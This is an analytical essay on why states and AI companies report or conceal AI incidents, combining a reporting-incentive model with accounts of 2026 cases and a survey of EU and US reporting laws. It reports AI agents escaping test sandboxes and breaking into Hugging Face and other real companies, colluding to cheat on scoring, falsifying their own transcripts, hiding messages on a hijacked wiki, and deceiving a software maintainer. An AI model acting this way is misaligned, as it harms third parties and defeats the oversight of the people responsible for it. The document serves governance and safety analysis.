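Article 12 of the Pandemic Agreement, which WHO's members adopted in May 2025, would offer more substantial benefits through a system for pathogen access and benefit-sharing (PABS). Countries would share samples and genetic sequences of dangerous pathogens, and manufacturers would share the products that result. Under the text that WHO put to its members, participating manufacturers would aim to make 20 percent of their output of vaccines, treatments and tests available to WHO during a pandemic emergency. They would donate at least 10 percent of output and sell the rest of that share at affordable prices.

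This would encourage reporting less than it seems, because WHO would distribute the products by risk and need. A country that raised the alarm would have no better claim to them than one that hid its cases. There is a good moral reason for this rule, since patients should not go without vaccine because their government was slow. But in the reporting formula, help counts only if a country would lose it by staying silent. A country that shares a sample early gains if the vaccine arrives sooner, but so does everyone else.

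The system does not exist yet, because governments have not agreed on the annex that would govern it. In May 2026 they gave themselves another year (Buder, 2026, *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement*). African governments want countries that supply pathogens to keep control of samples and raw data. The European Union wants to build on existing laboratories and databases, and worries that rigid contracts would slow research. In September, *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) reported some convergence but no consensus. On 13 November, governments were still aiming for May 2027 (WHO, 2026, *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex*). The agreement opens for signature only once they have adopted the annex, and it then needs 60 ratifications (CIDRAP, *World Health Assembly adopts Pandemic Agreement, ups funding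 for WHO*). The United States will not be bound by it (BBC, *WHO agrees legally binding pandemic treaty*).

Bargaining over rewards can cause delay. Laxminarayan and colleagues mention that Indonesia demanded access to vaccines in return for samples of H5N1 bird flu. Its complaint was fair, since poor countries had supplied viruses for vaccines they could not afford. But a state that expects something in return for its data has a reason to withhold them until it has agreed on terms, and an AI power could do the same with the logs of an escaped AI agent.

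### Penalties for silence

The leading case on a state's failure to warn is *Corfu Channel*, which the International Court of Justice decided in 1949. In October 1946 two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters, and more than forty sailors died. Britain could not prove who had laid the mines, but the court held Albania responsible because Albania must have known about them and had not warned the ships. Albanian lookouts had reported the ships nearly two hours before the first explosion, which left enough time to warn them. The judges relied partly on the principle that a state must not knowingly let others use its territory to violate the rights of other states.

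Much depended on what Albania knew. The court refused to presume that a state knows everything that happens on its territory. But Albania controlled the evidence, so the judges let Britain rely on circumstantial proof, such as Albania's close watch on the channel. Southland could similarly argue that Northland knew about the port break-in if Northland's regulator had a report of it on file. If the company had told nobody, Southland would have a much weaker case.

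The International Law Commission, the UN body that drafts and codifies international law, proposed a broader duty in its 2001 articles on preventing transboundary harm from hazardous activities. Article 17 would require a state to notify any other state that an emergency is likely to affect, without delay and by the fastest means available. Article 14 would let it withhold data vital to national security or industrial secrets, as long as it cooperates in good faith and shares as much as it can. Governments have never turned the articles into a treaty, and the articles cover only harm caused through "physical consequences". That might include harm from an AI agent opening a dam's floodgates, but probably not from one copying a port's passwords.

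States have rarely paid compensation for concealment. Albania refused to pay the £843,947 the court awarded and settled only in 1992, for $2 million, in a deal that also returned gold looted from it during the war. No government took the Soviet Union to court over Chernobyl. When a Soviet nuclear-powered satellite scattered debris over northern Canada in 1978, Canada complained that Moscow had given no warning. The Soviet Union eventually paid C$3 million, about half of Canada's claim. But the claim was for the clean-up rather than the failure to warn, and a 1972 treaty makes states liable for such damage whether or not they warn anyone.

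China's experience after COVID-19 was similar. Missouri sued it in an American court, and in 2024 an appeals court ruled that sovereign immunity barred every claim except one about hoarding protective equipment. A judge awarded Missouri about $24 billion on that claim in 2025. China had not taken part in the case and rejected the judgment. In April 2020, Australia called for an independent inquiry into the pandemic, and China soon imposed tariffs on Australian barley and wine. Beijing cited unfair pricing, but the tariffs looked a lot like retaliation, which suggests that a powerful state can punish others for even asking what it concealed.

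Informal penalties such as lost trust are harder to count and may be larger than legal ones, but on this record Northland's ministers could reasonably expect no legal penalty. In the invented example, setting the penalty to zero raises the detection rate at which reporting becomes the better choice from 0.53 to 0.8.

### The costs of an AI report

A report of an AI incident may expose a weakness that nobody has fixed. If the agent entered the port through a flaw in widely used software, every government that learns of the flaw can exploit it until the maker releases a fix. Northland could leave the flaw out of its first message, but then Southland could not protect its other ports. The weakness may also lie in the model, which might ignore its limits when given a certain kind of instruction. The company may need weeks to train this behaviour away, and the same kind of instruction may work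 on its competitors' models.

The report also gives a rival information about the home state's capabilities. Southland's specialists could use a timeline of the break-in to work out how long the agent operated without help, which defences stopped it, and how many days the company took to notice. The delay in noticing may be the most sensitive detail, because it would reveal to a hostile intelligence service how closely the company watches its systems.

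Market bans are a realistic prospect. In March 2023 OpenAI disclosed that a bug in ChatGPT had shown some users the titles of other people's conversations and, in some cases, their payment details. Within about a week Italy's data protection authority ordered the company to stop processing Italians' data, and ChatGPT was unavailable there for roughly four weeks. The authority cited the leak but also objected to how OpenAI had collected training data and to the lack of age checks. Users had already noticed the bug, so OpenAI could hardly have concealed it.

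Governments would also be tempted to ban foreign AI systems for political cover, especially if they cannot inspect the systems themselves. But banning a product that hospitals and banks rely on hurts more than banning pork, and Ge's model suggests that this dependence protects the supplier. US allies use American AI systems throughout their economies, so they might treat American companies more mildly than Chinese ones. Australia and Taiwan barred the Chinese company DeepSeek's AI from government devices in early 2025 without waiting for an incident. Such restrictions leave China with less to lose by reporting an incident later, though they do little to encourage goodwill.

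Export controls give China an additional reason not to report an AI incident. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, and a Chinese report that a domestic model had broken into foreign networks would give American officials an argument for tightening the rules. Chinese officials would have to weigh that risk against any help the United States might send. American officials reporting to China would have less reason to worry about chip controls than their Chinese counterparts, but they would run a greater risk of giving away a technical lead.

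AI has not even a weak equivalent of Article 43 of the International Health Regulations. States could promise that any restriction after a report would cover only the system involved, expire after a fixed period unless renewed, and come with written reasons. If governments behaved as they did in the 2009 H1N1 pandemic, most would keep the promise. That might be enough if only small markets broke it, but a ban by the European Union alone could cost a company more than bans by forty small countries.

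Such a promise would also bind only governments. *Trust, risk, and the challenge of information sharing during a health emergency* points out that travellers and businesses react on their own, and reports that hotels in China lost 80 percent of their guests during SARS. Some of those guests were avoiding the disease itself and would have stayed away however the news came out. An AI company's customers may likewise leave because of what its agent did, but they learn about it sooner if the state reports it.

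### What a receiving state could offer

After an AI incident, much of what the home state needs is on machines in the affected state, whereas help after a nuclear accident usually travels to the home state. Southland's police can order a hosting company to disconnect servers that Northland has no legal right to touch. The port's logs may show whether the agent left copies of itself or passed the passwords on. If thieves are running a stolen model in Southland, Southland's courts can order the computers seized. Northland cannot easily get any of this elsewhere, so Southland has something to trade even if it has no advanced AI industry.

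Most of this help is of little use once the agent has stopped, because the company that built it probably understands it better than anyone in Southland. Help with a stolen model also quickly becomes less useful, because seizing one server achieves little if the thieves have already made copies. Southland has no evidence to offer about a failure that never left the laboratory.

Rivalry reduces the value of a report further. If Northland asks Southland to search the port's computers for traces of the agent, Southland's specialists could use those traces to study how the agent works. The confidentiality rule in the nuclear assistance convention would not solve this, since Southland already has the traces and may keep whatever it learns from them. This hardly matters between close allies, but a government may prefer that its agent's traces go unnoticed on a rival's network.

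States could also make help conditional on a report, as the meningitis programme did. For example, only countries that report their own incidents might get early access to a shared list of flaws in AI systems. But withholding a security fix from a government that doesn't report would leave its hospitals, and everyone connected to them, exposed. The Pandemic Agreement provides for vaccines to be distributed by need because of the same objection. An affected state's offer to limit its own response raises fewer ethical concerns. Southland could agree in advance to waive compensation for any incident that Northland reports within, say, two days. Southland would give up little if it would otherwise never have heard of the incident, and the waiver would directly reduce what Northland might have to pay after reporting, although other affected states could still make claims.

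## How hidden AI incidents come to light

Whether Northland reports an incident depends heavily on how likely others are to find out anyway, and for AI this likelihood is the hardest part of the reporting formula to estimate. The instruments at Forsmark would have detected the fallout whether or not Moscow reported the accident, but an AI agent that fails inside a laboratory may leave traces only in that laboratory's records. If the agent breaks into a foreign network, the victim may notice an intruder without realising that it was an AI system, let alone knowing whose system it was.

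As with the ruthenium cloud, somebody has to notice the incident and somebody has to trace it to the home state. If *n* is the chance of the first and *t* the chance of the second once the first has happened, then

*q* = *n* × *t*.

In the port example, *q* was 0.2, which could mean that Southland notices 40 percent of such break-ins and traces half of those. Northland reports only if *q* is at least 0.53. Even if the port's alarms caught every break-in, Northland would report only if investigators could trace at least 53 percent of them.

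### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for download. OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking skills on computers that should have had no open connection to the internet. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents got out on 8 July and broke into parts of Hugging Face's internal systems between 11 and 13 July.

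Hugging Face was the first to notice the intrusion, when its monitoring software flagged it. Its staff reconstructed the attack from a log of more than 17,000 events. They took two days to end it, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*. On 16 July, Hugging Face announced in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that AI agents had carried out the attack and that it had informed law enforcement. It did not know which model the agents ran on.

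OpenAI didn't know either. On 17 July its staff contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. (*Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which draws on a talk OpenAI gave in August, gives the date as 16 July.) On 19 July an alarm alerted OpenAI to agents misbehaving in its own research systems. While investigating, its staff found Hugging Face login details among the agents' files, and on 20 July they asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them because of the attack, and its investigators had found the address of an OpenAI server. The two companies realised that they were probably investigating the same incident, and OpenAI announced it the next day.

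Hugging Face knew that someone had broken in, and OpenAI had records of what its agents had been doing. The server address might eventually have led Hugging Face to OpenAI, but the agents had also used other people's accounts, so an investigator could have traced the break-in to those people first.

OpenAI had missed earlier signs. On 26 May an internal team saw an agent reach the internet without permission. On 27 June agents probing the research network set off an alarm, and the staff on call decided the test could continue. OpenAI took a compromised server offline on 5 July but resumed testing two days later. It concedes that some of these signals could have triggered an earlier response. The nine-day gap between the break-in and the call of 20 July therefore seems to be due more to ignorance than to concealment, and a duty to report what a company knows would not have shortened it.

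Two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, then spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. About 700 of the agents joined the attack, apparently mainly to learn how the test was scored so that they could cheat. Hugging Face could hardly have learned any of this from its own logs.

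The investigation also shows how much outsiders depend on the company. OpenAI set the period that the researchers could examine, and its response to the incident was outside their remit. It could also remove non-public information from their report, and it removed some details of how it had trained the main model. The researchers at first had about 285 transcripts of agents' work, and they substantially revised their findings after receiving nearly 1,200 more on their third visit. Agents had falsified entries in about 7 percent of the transcripts. The falsifications found were small tests, but Wijk and colleagues could not rule out subtler ones. A government that receives an AI company's logs therefore has to consider whether the agents, as well as the company, tampered with them.

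### One disclosure leads to others

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, to check its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the review, which began on 23 July and covered 141,006 test runs. By the next day, staff had found that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations, in one case obtaining several hundred rows of data from a working database. The earliest incidents dated from April. Anthropic notified the organisations on 27 July and the public on 30 July. It reached two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

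All three incidents involved tests run with Irregular, an outside company that measures how well AI models can hack. In late July Irregular told the other AI companies concerned, according to The Straits Times' *Gemini hacked 3 companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI* (2026). OpenAI and Meta disclosed similar cases in August.

In May, Google's Gemini model was taking a security test from Irregular against a fictional company that shared its name with a real one. The test computers were connected to the internet by mistake, and Gemini broke into three real companies. Google says Gemini stopped once it recognised that they were real. The Wall Street Journal reported the incident on 18 September, and Google confirmed it the same day (Sabin, 2026, *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*). *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) notes that Google told the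 public only when the Journal asked for comment, nearly two months after it could have done so. Chinese officials could read about the incident within a day in Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026).

Google did make sure that the three companies knew, and it says the break-ins caused no damage, so it may have considered the matter closed. But the delay fits poorly with the theory of unravelling. Three of Irregular's clients had already admitted to incidents, which should have made a fourth client's silence suspicious. Yet Google stayed silent for weeks, perhaps because few outsiders knew that it was a client.

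### How long the news took

Several other cases became known in 2026, including one at Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes how one agent tried to deceive the maintainer of a public software project into accepting harmful code, which the maintainer refused. AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions, 17 by agents running on an Anthropic model and two by an agent running on an OpenAI model. AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic on 28 July and stopped the tests within an hour.

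*The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes two cases that Anthropic disclosed in October. One model sent 20 incomplete visa applications to the real State Department website when a practice form failed to load, and another sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. OpenAI's agents took over a disused German wiki to exchange messages, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026) reports that outsiders gained access to the model in April.

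The table lists these cases and an OpenAI agent's break-in at Australia's Medicare statistics portal. The last two columns show days from the event unless otherwise noted. A dash marks a date that the companies and reporters named above did not give.

| Case | Event | Discovery | Who disclosed it | Days until affected party knew | Days until its government knew |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outsiders using Mythos | April | — | Bloomberg, 21 April | — | — |
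| Claude, three organisations | From April | 24 July | Anthropic, 30 July | At least 88 for the earliest | — |
| OpenAI agents, German wiki | Spring | — | — | — | — |
| Gemini, three companies | May | Late July | Wall Street Journal, 18 September | — | — |
| Anthropic model, US visa forms | May and August | — | Anthropic, October | — | — |
| OpenAI agents, Hugging Face | 11–13 July | By 16 July (victim), 20 July (OpenAI) | Hugging Face, 16 July | 5 at most, and 9 to learn whose agents | 5 at most, without the source |
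| Anthropic model, police tip | July | Late September | Anthropic, October | At least 62 | At least 62 |
| Agents in AISI's tests | 25–28 July | 28 July | AISI, 4 August | 10 at most | — |
| OpenAI model, website | — | Late July | OpenAI, 4 August | — | — |
| Meta model | — | Late July | Meta, August | — | — |
| OpenAI agent, Medicare portal | — | — | — | About 30 after OpenAI found out | The same |

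The last column is nearly empty. Companies publish when they told victims and the public, but seldom when a government heard. The European Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed a report on the German wiki but would not say when. By one account, an unsigned article called *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies*, a Commission official said in July that both companies had told it of incidents before the public knew. If so, a foreign regulator with power over a large market heard early, even though it is doubtful whether any law required a report on Hugging Face. (Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, discuss that case.)

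Like the nuclear accidents, these cases are a biased sample, because the table can't include incidents that stayed hidden. Suppose there are 100 incidents, outsiders discover 20, and companies disclose 10 of the other 80. The public then knows of 30, two-thirds of which outsiders discovered. Estimating *q* from those 30 would give 0.67, when the true value is 0.2. Catalogues such as the AI Incident Database have the same problem because they compile published reports.

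Because of this bias, the table should overrepresent cases that outsiders discovered. Even so, Hugging Face is the only victim in it that clearly discovered a successful break-in before anyone else did. Outside detection is probably even rarer among incidents that never became public.

The sample is narrow in other ways too. Every AI system in it came from an American company. Chinese companies may have had fewer such incidents, looked for them less, or disclosed fewer of them, and the table doesn't show which. Most of the cases also happened during tests, when companies keep full, searchable records. When a customer runs an agent, the records may stay with the customer, who has less reason to search them.

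### Who could find an incident, and whom they could tell

**Victims' logs** show that someone broke in, especially if the intruder was as noisy as the agents at Hugging Face. They often don't reveal quiet intrusions, as the two organisations Anthropic contacted found out. A victim can usually tell its own government, which can then make enquiries abroad, but the victim may not know which country the government should ask.

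**Agent attribution**, which means tracing an agent to the company that built or runs it, would fill that gap. Southland could publish the addresses and accounts that an intruder used and ask AI companies everywhere to search their records for a match. OpenAI and Hugging Face identified the agents in roughly this way, though by accident. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from the research group GovAI, recommends more reliable attribution and rules on which data developers must keep. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) says the records would need to cover an agent's messages, its tool use and the systems it connected to, among other things. It also warns that the EU's six-month minimum for keeping logs may be too short for a slow attack. The first of Anthropic's visa forms went out in May and the public heard about it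 in October, which supports the warning.

But the company runs the search itself. If it finds a match and denies it, Southland is in the same position as Europe was with the ruthenium cloud. Attribution is even harder for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Hugging Face used one on its own computers to analyse the attack, so that the attack data never left its systems. An attacker could also run such a model on their own computers, and the model's developer would have no record to search.

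Independent researchers can find whatever agents leave in public places, such as a wiki or a code repository. They can't see into private networks, but they can generally publish what they find, so foreign governments can read it. An international body could gather such findings, as WHO does with unofficial reports of disease. Testing companies like Irregular see far more, but they have clients to protect. Irregular told the AI companies in July, and a newspaper told the public about Gemini.

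**Government evaluators** such as AISI see how a model behaves in their own tests, sometimes before its release, but not what happens inside the developer's systems. AISI gets its access through voluntary agreements, as Country News points out. A government can share its evaluator's findings with another government, but if it warned foreign states about an American company's model without asking the company first, the company might be slower to provide its next model.

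**Embedded evaluators** are the newest source. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six METR staff would have access much like employees'. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI described agreements with four groups, including METR, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. These groups publish independently within an agreed scope, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

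These evaluators can see failures that leave no trace outside the company. They may miss a lot, since a few people cannot read everything and Anthropic's July review alone covered 141,006 runs. The arrangements don't extend to Google, Meta or any Chinese company. A private warning to a foreign government would probably breach confidentiality, so Southland would most likely learn of an incident when the evaluators published.

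**Whistleblowers** can reveal incidents that a company knows about but won't disclose. Bloomberg learned about the unauthorised use of Mythos from a person familiar with the matter, who supported the account with screenshots and a live demonstration. But insiders can't report an incident that nobody at the company has noticed, and Anthropic did not know of its April break-ins until July. An employee who goes straight to a foreign government also risks prosecution, because American law makes it a crime to pass on trade secrets for a foreign government's benefit. A journalist or a domestic regulator is a safer choice.

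**Intelligence services** might read a company's incident logs if they have broken into its network, and their job is to inform their own governments. Those governments can rarely use the information openly without revealing how they got it. In the repeated game, spying therefore raises *p*, the chance that the other state notices, much more than *q*. No case in the table is known to have come from an intelligence service, but we would expect that whether or not these services had found any.

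### Which incidents are likely to surface

Theft and misuse have a fair chance of coming to light, mostly because the developer is a victim and wants to know. Google detected a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts that seemed intended to copy Gemini, according to eWeek's *Hackers Try to Clone Google’s Gemini With 100,000+ AI Probes*. Fortune (2025) describes an earlier Google report on government-backed hackers who used the model. But developers can't monitor a stolen model once thieves run it on their own machines, and people defrauded with its help may not realize that AI was involved. Outside detection matters less for theft and misuse, since the home state usually has its own reasons to report them.

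An agent loose abroad is likely to be noticed if it is still running and its activity is conspicuous. One that acted quietly and has stopped probably won't be, and the guess of 0.2 for that case now looks too high. The port would have to notice the break-in and someone would have to trace it, but two of the organisations that Claude entered had noticed nothing before Anthropic called. Disclosure elsewhere may partly make up for this, as in July, when one admission led other companies and their contractor to search old records. Northland's ministers might therefore worry that a similar incident elsewhere will later expose theirs.

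Failures inside a laboratory are the least likely to come to light. OpenAI's agents had been exchanging unauthorised messages since May, and in early July their activity knocked out an internal server. The public learned of this only in August, after the Hugging Face break-in forced OpenAI to explain itself. Without the break-in, the maker of the server software would still have known about a flaw in its product, but probably nobody outside OpenAI would have known about the agents. Embedded evaluators should make discovery more likely at two companies, but in the earlier example the home state would prefer to report such failures only if outsiders discovered at least 45 percent of them.

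A state's radar will pick up many military drones that stray across its border, but if a targeting system fails at a test range, only the armed forces that run it, their contractors and perhaps a foreign spy will know. The table contains no military cases. This is not evidence that none occurred, because secrecy laws bind most of the people who could have disclosed one.

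## How definitions and thresholds leave room not to report

Many incidents that outsiders never discover are also ones that no law requires anyone to report. In the port case, nobody died, the cranes kept working, and the agent took some passwords but broke nothing. The company could conclude that most current AI reporting laws didn't apply and file its logs away without violating them. Northland's government could do the same under a treaty with similar terms.

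A loosely worded duty to report affects the reporting formula because a state incurs the penalty for hiding an incident, *s*, only if others can show that it should have reported. Suppose the wording lets Northland say that it judged in good faith that the break-in was minor. If that lowers *s* from 5 to 1 in the invented example, the detection rate at which reporting becomes the better choice rises from 0.53 to 0.73.

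### Where the room comes from

The word "incident" itself leaves some room not to report. The EU's AI Act defines a "serious incident" but not an "incident". The European Commission's draft reporting guidance, *Bozza di linee guida Commissione UE 23 settembre 2025* (2025), describes an incident as an unplanned deviation in how a system performs. That description fits a machine that breaks down better than it fits Gemini's break-ins, where testers asked the model to attack a company and it competently attacked real ones instead. A lawyer could argue that the model performed as planned and that the mistake was in the test.

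The required level of harm gives companies more room not to report. Under the Act, a disruption of critical infrastructure counts only if it is both serious and irreversible. According to the law firm Freshfields, the draft guidance calls a disruption irreversible when the service can't be reliably restored without a long delay, for example because equipment must be rebuilt or essential records are lost. An agent that stopped the port's cranes for a day would probably not meet this threshold. The guidance also limits reportable violations of fundamental rights to serious ones that affect many people. DLA Piper (2025), another law firm, finds many of the Act's terms vague or undefined. A cautious company might respond by reporting more, but it decides whether to report before any regulator knows about the incident.

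Proof of cause is less of an obstacle in principle, because an indirect link is enough, according to Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents*. For example, an AI system might misread a medical test, and the patient might come to harm after a doctor acts on the result. But somebody has to know about both the AI system's role and the harm. If criminals bought the port's stolen passwords and used them months later to hold the port to ransom, the company would know about the passwords and Southland would know about the ransom, but neither could connect them.

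Reporting deadlines also leave room not to report, depending on when they start. *EU AI Act Serious Incident Reporting*, a guide for companies, explains that under Article 73 a company must report as soon as it has established that its system caused the harm, or probably did, and no later than 15 days after it becomes aware of the incident. The 15-day limit stops a company from postponing its report by investigating for months. But the limit runs only from awareness, so a company that rarely reads its logs will face few deadlines. The health regulations have a similar weakness, because their 24-hour limit starts only when a state has finished its own assessment.

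Some activities fall outside the laws entirely. The AI Act does not apply to systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, or to research and testing before a company releases a model. California's definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity by the federal government. The research exemption matters most for the incidents of 2026, because most of the known ones happened during tests.

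### What the laws require

The table compares the EU's rules with those of California, New York and Illinois. California's law is in force, and Fischer and Presta note that the other two states' laws take effect at the start of 2027.

| Rule | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Do near misses count? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 (high-risk systems) | A "serious incident" under Article 3(49): death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | Authority of the member state where the incident occurred | No |
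| EU AI Act, Article 55 (general-purpose models with systemic risk) | A serious incident | "Without undue delay" | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | No |
| EU Code of Practice (voluntary) | A serious incident, including a serious cybersecurity breach | 2 to 15 days by severity; 5 for a breach | AI Office | No, but a breach can count without injury |
| California, SB 53 | A "critical safety incident" | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour report, a suitable authority such as the police | Only some deception by a model |
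| New York, RAISE Act | Essentially as in California | 72 hours | Office in the Department of Financial Services | As in California |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Essentially as in California | 72 hours | State authorities | As in California |

The Code of Practice describes how companies can comply with Article 55. After the first report, a company that has signed the Code sends updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025).

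LawAI, a legal research group, points out that the three state laws define a critical safety incident identically, and that three of its four categories require actual harm. Those three are unauthorised access to a model's weights that leads to injury or death, a loss of control that does the same, and the harm that results when a "catastrophic risk" comes true. A catastrophic risk means more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The remaining category covers a model that deceives its developer to get round the developer's controls. If a foreign intelligence service copied the weights of the most capable model in California, the company would have no duty to report the theft under SB 53 until somebody got hurt. (Gomez and colleagues read the law as also covering property damage.)

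The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 also counted events such as the theft of a model's weights if they gave clear evidence of a greater risk of critical harm. That would have covered some near misses, but the state later replaced the wording with California's narrower definition.

None of these rules requires an American state to tell a foreign government anything, or the EU to tell a country outside it. But the EU's rules do require American companies to report directly to the EU, so an affected government there can learn of an incident without help from the US government.

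No US federal statute clearly requires companies to report an agent's escape. In October 2026 the White House's new Super Intelligence Force said that developers must disclose incidents immediately. Hoefer recounts that it put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing a process. "Immediately" sets a short deadline but doesn't specify which incidents count. *Congress moves at tech pace* describes a federal bill from July 2026 that would override the reporting rules of all three states.

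Most countries that an AI incident could harm have no leading AI developer of their own. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, examined rules on risk assessment, evaluation, prohibitions and incident reporting in twenty such jurisdictions, counting the EU as one. They found that only 22 percent of the provisions were in binding law. Most reporting duties used channels created for other purposes and applied to the businesses those older rules already covered. A port in such a country might have to report a break-in because it is a port. Its government would then learn what the port had noticed, if anything, but would hear nothing from the foreign company whose AI agent broke in.

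Schwab and colleagues also found the same gaps that earlier research had identified in EU and Californian law: no way to add up related incidents that are each too small to report, no duty to report near misses, and no rule for irreversible harm. One might have expected countries that mainly receive reports to ask for more, since they have few incidents of their own to admit. They may have had other priorities, or doubted that a foreign company would comply.

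### The Hugging Face break-in under these laws

California officials said the break-in at Hugging Face fell below the state's reporting threshold, according to GovAI. It did not meet the categories that require harm, because nobody was hurt and no estimate puts the damage near a billion dollars. The deception category is a closer call. OpenAI's agents had exchanged messages that the company meant to prevent, and some had falsified entries in their transcripts. But the category excludes deception during a test designed to provoke it, and it requires the behaviour to show a materially greater risk of catastrophe. LawAI considers it "far from clear" whether the three state laws would have required a report. The officials' reading is probably the more natural one, but it means that an attack by about 700 agents on another company created no duty to tell anyone in California, where OpenAI has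 its headquarters.

OpenAI notified the EU, but lawyers disagree about whether it had to. Küsters argues in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the break-in probably falls outside the AI Act's reporting rules because OpenAI had not released the model chiefly responsible. Article 2(8) exempts testing before release, and the reporting duty in Article 55 applies to models on the market. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) conclude in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the break-in was reportable, but warn that future incidents may not be.

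The research exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. MLex (2026), a regulatory news service, reports that it is unclear how this exception applies when a model escapes from a test that was supposed to be contained. OpenAI didn't plan a real-world test, but research is presumably exempt because it stays in the laboratory, so it would be odd if the exemption covered a test that ended up inside another company's servers.

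Even if the Act covered the model, someone would have to show serious harm. Fischer and Presta doubt that the break-in fits any of the four kinds of harm in Article 3(49). The Commission has said that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, but that guidance isn't binding. OpenAI's clearest duty came from the Code of Practice, which lists such breaches and which OpenAI voluntarily signed in full. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* adds that the Code's reporting commitments apply throughout a model's life, including before release.

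Whether a company meets the Code's five-day limit also depends on when the clock starts. OpenAI's staff linked its agents to the attack only on 20 July, a week after the break-in ended, so five days counted from then would have ended on 25 July. If the Commission heard before the public did on 21 July, OpenAI was well within that limit.

A threshold based on harm is harder to apply to the German wiki. OpenAI's agents had made about 18,000 posts on the site over two months, and outside researchers found them. Nobody has shown that the agents stole or damaged anything. The Next Web concludes that no deadline clearly applies when a model does something unintended but causes no concrete harm. OpenAI's leaders knew about the wiki for weeks before the company confirmed the story on 5 September. The Commission has refused to say when it received the report, so it is impossible to tell whether it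 had to wait too.

OpenAI filed reports in two cases where it may not have been legally required to. This is some evidence that companies don't always use gaps in the rules to avoid reporting. But Hugging Face had already announced one incident, and researchers had found the other, so neither case shows what a company does when nobody else knows about an incident.

### Whether the EU has opened an investigation

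Reports differ on what the Commission has done since. As of 6 December 2026, it had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information but had not opened a formal investigation.

The confusion comes from the word "investigating". By early September the Commission had sent questions about security, safety and copyright to some AI developers, which it did not name. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) called this the first reported use of the Commission's new powers. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) said the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the summer's break-ins. Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) repeated this, and Fischer and Presta later wrote that the AI Office had "opened an investigation".

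Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, had announced only that the AI Office had "sent requests for information" on matters such as security and outside evaluation, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). On 24 November, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) still described the Commission as questioning OpenAI and Anthropic. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that formal proceedings could open that month or slip to January. A spokesperson told Bloomberg that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies, according to Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026).

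A formal investigation could end in a fine of up to 3 percent of a company's yearly sales. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research, and that the Commission also wanted to know whether the agents had hit any organisations based in the EU. A company may therefore report an incident voluntarily and still face a penalty for the incident itself.

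The AI Office reportedly sent its October questions because the documents the companies had volunteered were insufficient. A regulator needs to follow up to be useful, but another company with a doubtful case will notice that disclosure led to questions and perhaps a fine, which increases *c*. If the threshold is unclear, that company can legally choose not to report.

### Testing a threshold on ten incidents

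Gomez and colleagues examined how such thresholds fail by building one and applying it to ten incidents. Assessors apply the framework's eight criteria in order and sort each incident into one of three groups: escalate, meaning countries need to coordinate a response; alert, meaning they should share information or offer help; or discard.

In one of the ten incidents, thousands of unconnected users of the chatbot Grok had its image generator make sexualised pictures of real people, including children, without their consent. At the peak, it produced about 6,700 such images an hour. The table shows how the criteria apply to this case.

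| Criterion | Question | Answer for the Grok images |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Causation | Did AI help cause the incident? | Yes |
| 2. Scope | Does an existing legal exemption apply, such as one for military use? | No |
| 3. Immediate escalation | Did AI help someone towards a weapon of mass destruction, did a model's weights leak, or did the developer lose control? | No |
| 4. Pattern | Does the incident share a root cause with others? | Yes, so assessors treat the images as one incident |
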